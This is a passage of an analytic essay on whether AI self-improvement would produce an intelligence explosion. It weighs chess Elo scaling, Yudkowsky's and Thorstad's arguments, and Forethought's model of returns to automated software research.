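Liedes goes slightly too far, because game results show how often one player beats another as well as which is better. But they don't show how much design work a rating is worth, which Felten's argument requires. At 75 points per doubling, the odds of winning grow as (computing power)^0.62. If design ability followed the odds instead of the rating, Felten's equation would give growth of about T^2.7, and with the value of β for chips the growth would be explosive. The square of the odds is a third scale that predicts games equally well, and it would give even faster growth. Chess federations chose a scale that makes results easy to predict, and that choice isn't evidence about research.

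Some findings do not depend on the scale, such as how much extra time an old program needs to match a new one, and how long programs took to improve enough to beat their predecessors 64% to 36%. For thirty years, each such improvement took about two years, even though each began with far more computing power than the last. If an explosion means that each new generation of machines arrives sooner than the last, then predicting one doesn't depend on the scale either, as long as everyone defines a generation in the same way. The straight line in chess is evidence that steady steps can need exponentially growing inputs. But chess programs did not design the computers they ran on, so the graph contains no feedback of the kind Good described.

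### From chess to a general law

Thorstad uses chess as part of a wider argument that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance on almost any measure. He relies on the regressions in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. He says critics who think these measures track intelligence poorly should supply better ones that show exponential growth. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He argues that anyone who believes this has to explain what "intelligence" means and why an increase in it would bring the powers that forecasters fear.

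This is a good reply to people who equate intelligence with computing power. But Thorstad usually defines growth in relative terms, so that going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Elo ratings cannot show whether relative growth was fast or slow, because their zero point is arbitrary. A program that improves from 2,000 to 2,050 has grown by 2.5%. If 1,500 were subtracted from everyone's rating, the system's predictions would not change, but the same program would have grown by 10%.

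There is now also at least one measure of the kind Thorstad asked for. METR's time horizon, introduced the year after his paper, has grown exponentially since 2019. This growth does not refute him, because the logarithm of the horizon has grown linearly, and nobody has shown whether the horizon or its logarithm corresponds to intelligence.

On internet forums, people have extended the argument to memory chips, rockets and animal brains, claiming as a general law that each step in ability takes another doubling of resources. Some use IQ in place of Elo, although test designers define IQ by how rare a score is among people, with 15 points to a standard deviation. If every tenfold increase in computation added 50 IQ points, going from 100 to 1,000 would take eighteen such increases, which seems to rule out anything godlike. However, a score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average.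 No person could score that high, and the score would not indicate what a machine could do.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, doubts that any such law exists. He lists processes with very different returns. Each doubling of computing power adds only a constant amount to a fixed chess program's strength. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but its processors also improved exponentially, and faster than the spending. Human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the previous step. All these observations can be true at once, so picking the one that looks most like AI does not settle whether an intelligence explosion will occur.

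### When the researchers speed up

Yudkowsky also works through the case in which returns are logarithmic. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains log(w), and reinvesting that gain brings the total to log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, reinvestment raises the total only from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. He calls this outcome an intelligence fizzle. This model is even more pessimistic than Felten's equation, in which improvements keep accumulating.

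He mainly objects to extending trends on a graph. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace past the point where computers would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Chips had improved at that pace because human engineers, thinking at human speed, were designing them. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers run on the computers, the next doubling should take 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total, 18 + 9 + 4.5 and so on, never exceeds 36 months.

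Yudkowsky expects research to go substantially faster once the researchers speed up, but he does not believe these numbers. He likens extrapolating from the chess trend to a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas criticised in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when governments tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. Similarly, human programmers and chip designers achieved a rise of 50 Elo points a year, but that rate need not hold for other designers.

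This is a strong objection to Felten's graph but not to his equation, which does let the designers improve. It also barely affects the gain per doubling, because experimenters measured that by changing only the computer's speed. Thorstad answers the point about halving times by noting that if nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In Yudkowsky's example, a doubling would then never take less than 1.8 months. Building a chip factory seems a likely candidate for that last tenth.

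For this reason, Yudkowsky expects an AI to begin with its own software. He says that modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one, and cites chess as an example. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 on a machine that could do 11.8 billion arithmetic operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a machine that could do 2.4 billion. At 60 points per doubling, the slower machine should have lowered the rating by about 140 points, so the better software made up for that loss and added another 500. The figure for Deep Blue also seems to leave out its special chess chips, so the true hardware gap was even larger. However, the two ratings come from different pools of opponents.

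The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, distrusts theories built on quantities that nobody has measured. He prefers to compare a future transition with earlier ones, such as the arrival of farming and industry, which raised the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky replies that everyone who reasons this way chooses a different set of past events. Felten chose chess, so his argument depends on how similar designing machines is to playing chess.

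### Bigger brains and small advantages

A comparison with human brains suggests that other ways of thinking may gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. AI Impacts estimates that doubling brain size adds about 300 Elo points. Brain size varies between people by about 10%, so doubling it is a change of about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to roughly two of intelligence. AI Impacts equates two standard deviations of intelligence with about 300 points at chess, an estimate it calls unjustified.

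The calculation extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the size of any human brain. The correlation may also have other causes, such as childhood nutrition, which Yudkowsky mentions. If brain size accounts for only half of it, the gain falls to 150 points per doubling. This equals the gain from doubling the training compute of a Hex network, which is a better comparison than a faster chess computer because a larger brain is more like a larger network than a longer search. Even 300 points per doubling would be a logarithmic return, so the figure casts doubt on the size of the gain in chess but not on the logarithmic shape of the curve.

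The essayist Gwern accepts that returns diminish but denies that this keeps the consequences small. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he replies to the related argument that an AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, because the difficulty of many problems grows so steeply with their size. He points out that good approximations are often enough. For the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, the largest exact solution he mentions covers 85,900 cities, but a program has found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest.

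Small advantages also add up. In Gwern's example, Komodo's rating of 3,358 against Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 gives it an expected score of 94% in a single game. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Each step in intelligence may also have required many more neurons in nature, since a human brain has about 113 times as many as a cat's, but people now control the planet.

Ramez Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as its designers might only be able to design an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent AI with almost no effort. Copying also matters for the equations above. An AI that learns to run on half the hardware can run twice as many copies, and two copies can do up to twice as much research.

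### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) builds a model on this idea. Hardware stays fixed, and AIs write research papers that make their own software more efficient. One AI starts by writing one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. The pace after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

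| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | progress accelerates |

New ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the last row, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times add up to only eight months.

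Forethought summarises this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If two researchers do exactly twice the work of one, r is 1/β in the notation used above. Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for SAT solvers. The uncertainty range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4.

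Chess is the only one of these fields below the threshold, which seems to support Felten, but the estimate depends on how many Elo points a doubling of efficiency is worth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converted Stockfish's progress into efficiency at about 99 points per doubling. If a doubling is worth fewer points, the same rise in rating represents more doublings, and r rises in proportion. At 70 points r would be 1.1, and at 50 points 1.6. It crosses the threshold at 79 points, so the rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling would put chess above the threshold for an explosion.

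Doubling computer speed increases playing strength more in fast games than in slow ones, so no single conversion between speed and strength is right for all games. Chess data therefore can't show whether r is above or below 1, even for chess software.

Erdil and colleagues also offer a better way to choose a scale than following tradition. Under their test, the right measure of output is one that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. Depending on the field, that may be the measured quantity, its logarithm or its exponential. For chess they chose ExpElo, the exponential of the rating, with a base that makes it proportional to efficiency. One remaining difficulty is deciding whether research effort should include only chess programmers or everyone who works on game-playing programs.

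Forethought guesses that r for AI software as a whole is currently between 1 and 4. It lowers this guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing, because past advances in software may have depended on better computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence as an open question. Training each new model also takes months, although more efficient training could shorten that.

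### Disagreements about facts and about scale

Forethought's model shows how similar the two sides' forecasts can be. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Forethought defines this as a fizzle, but software would still become about thirty times more efficient within a year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a much faster central forecast, in which the first year of AI-driven research has the same effect as a millionfold increase in computation.

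A millionfold increase in computation is about twenty doublings. At 60 Elo points per doubling, a chess program would gain 1,200 points. A language model improving at the rate of the Llama models would gain about 55 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Two people could expect the same machines on the same dates, yet one could call this logarithmic returns because they measure progress in index points, while the other could call it an explosion because they measure it in computation.

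Whether the twenty doublings would take one year or thirty is a factual disagreement. The answer depends on how much more research a better AI does, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware. Chess ratings are mainly evidence about how much each doubling helps once it arrives. Figures AI companies now publish about their own agents are more relevant, but they come from years in which computing power and staff grew while methods improved. Estimating r for a software explosion would require holding hardware fixed, varying the amount of AI research and measuring how much more efficient the software became.
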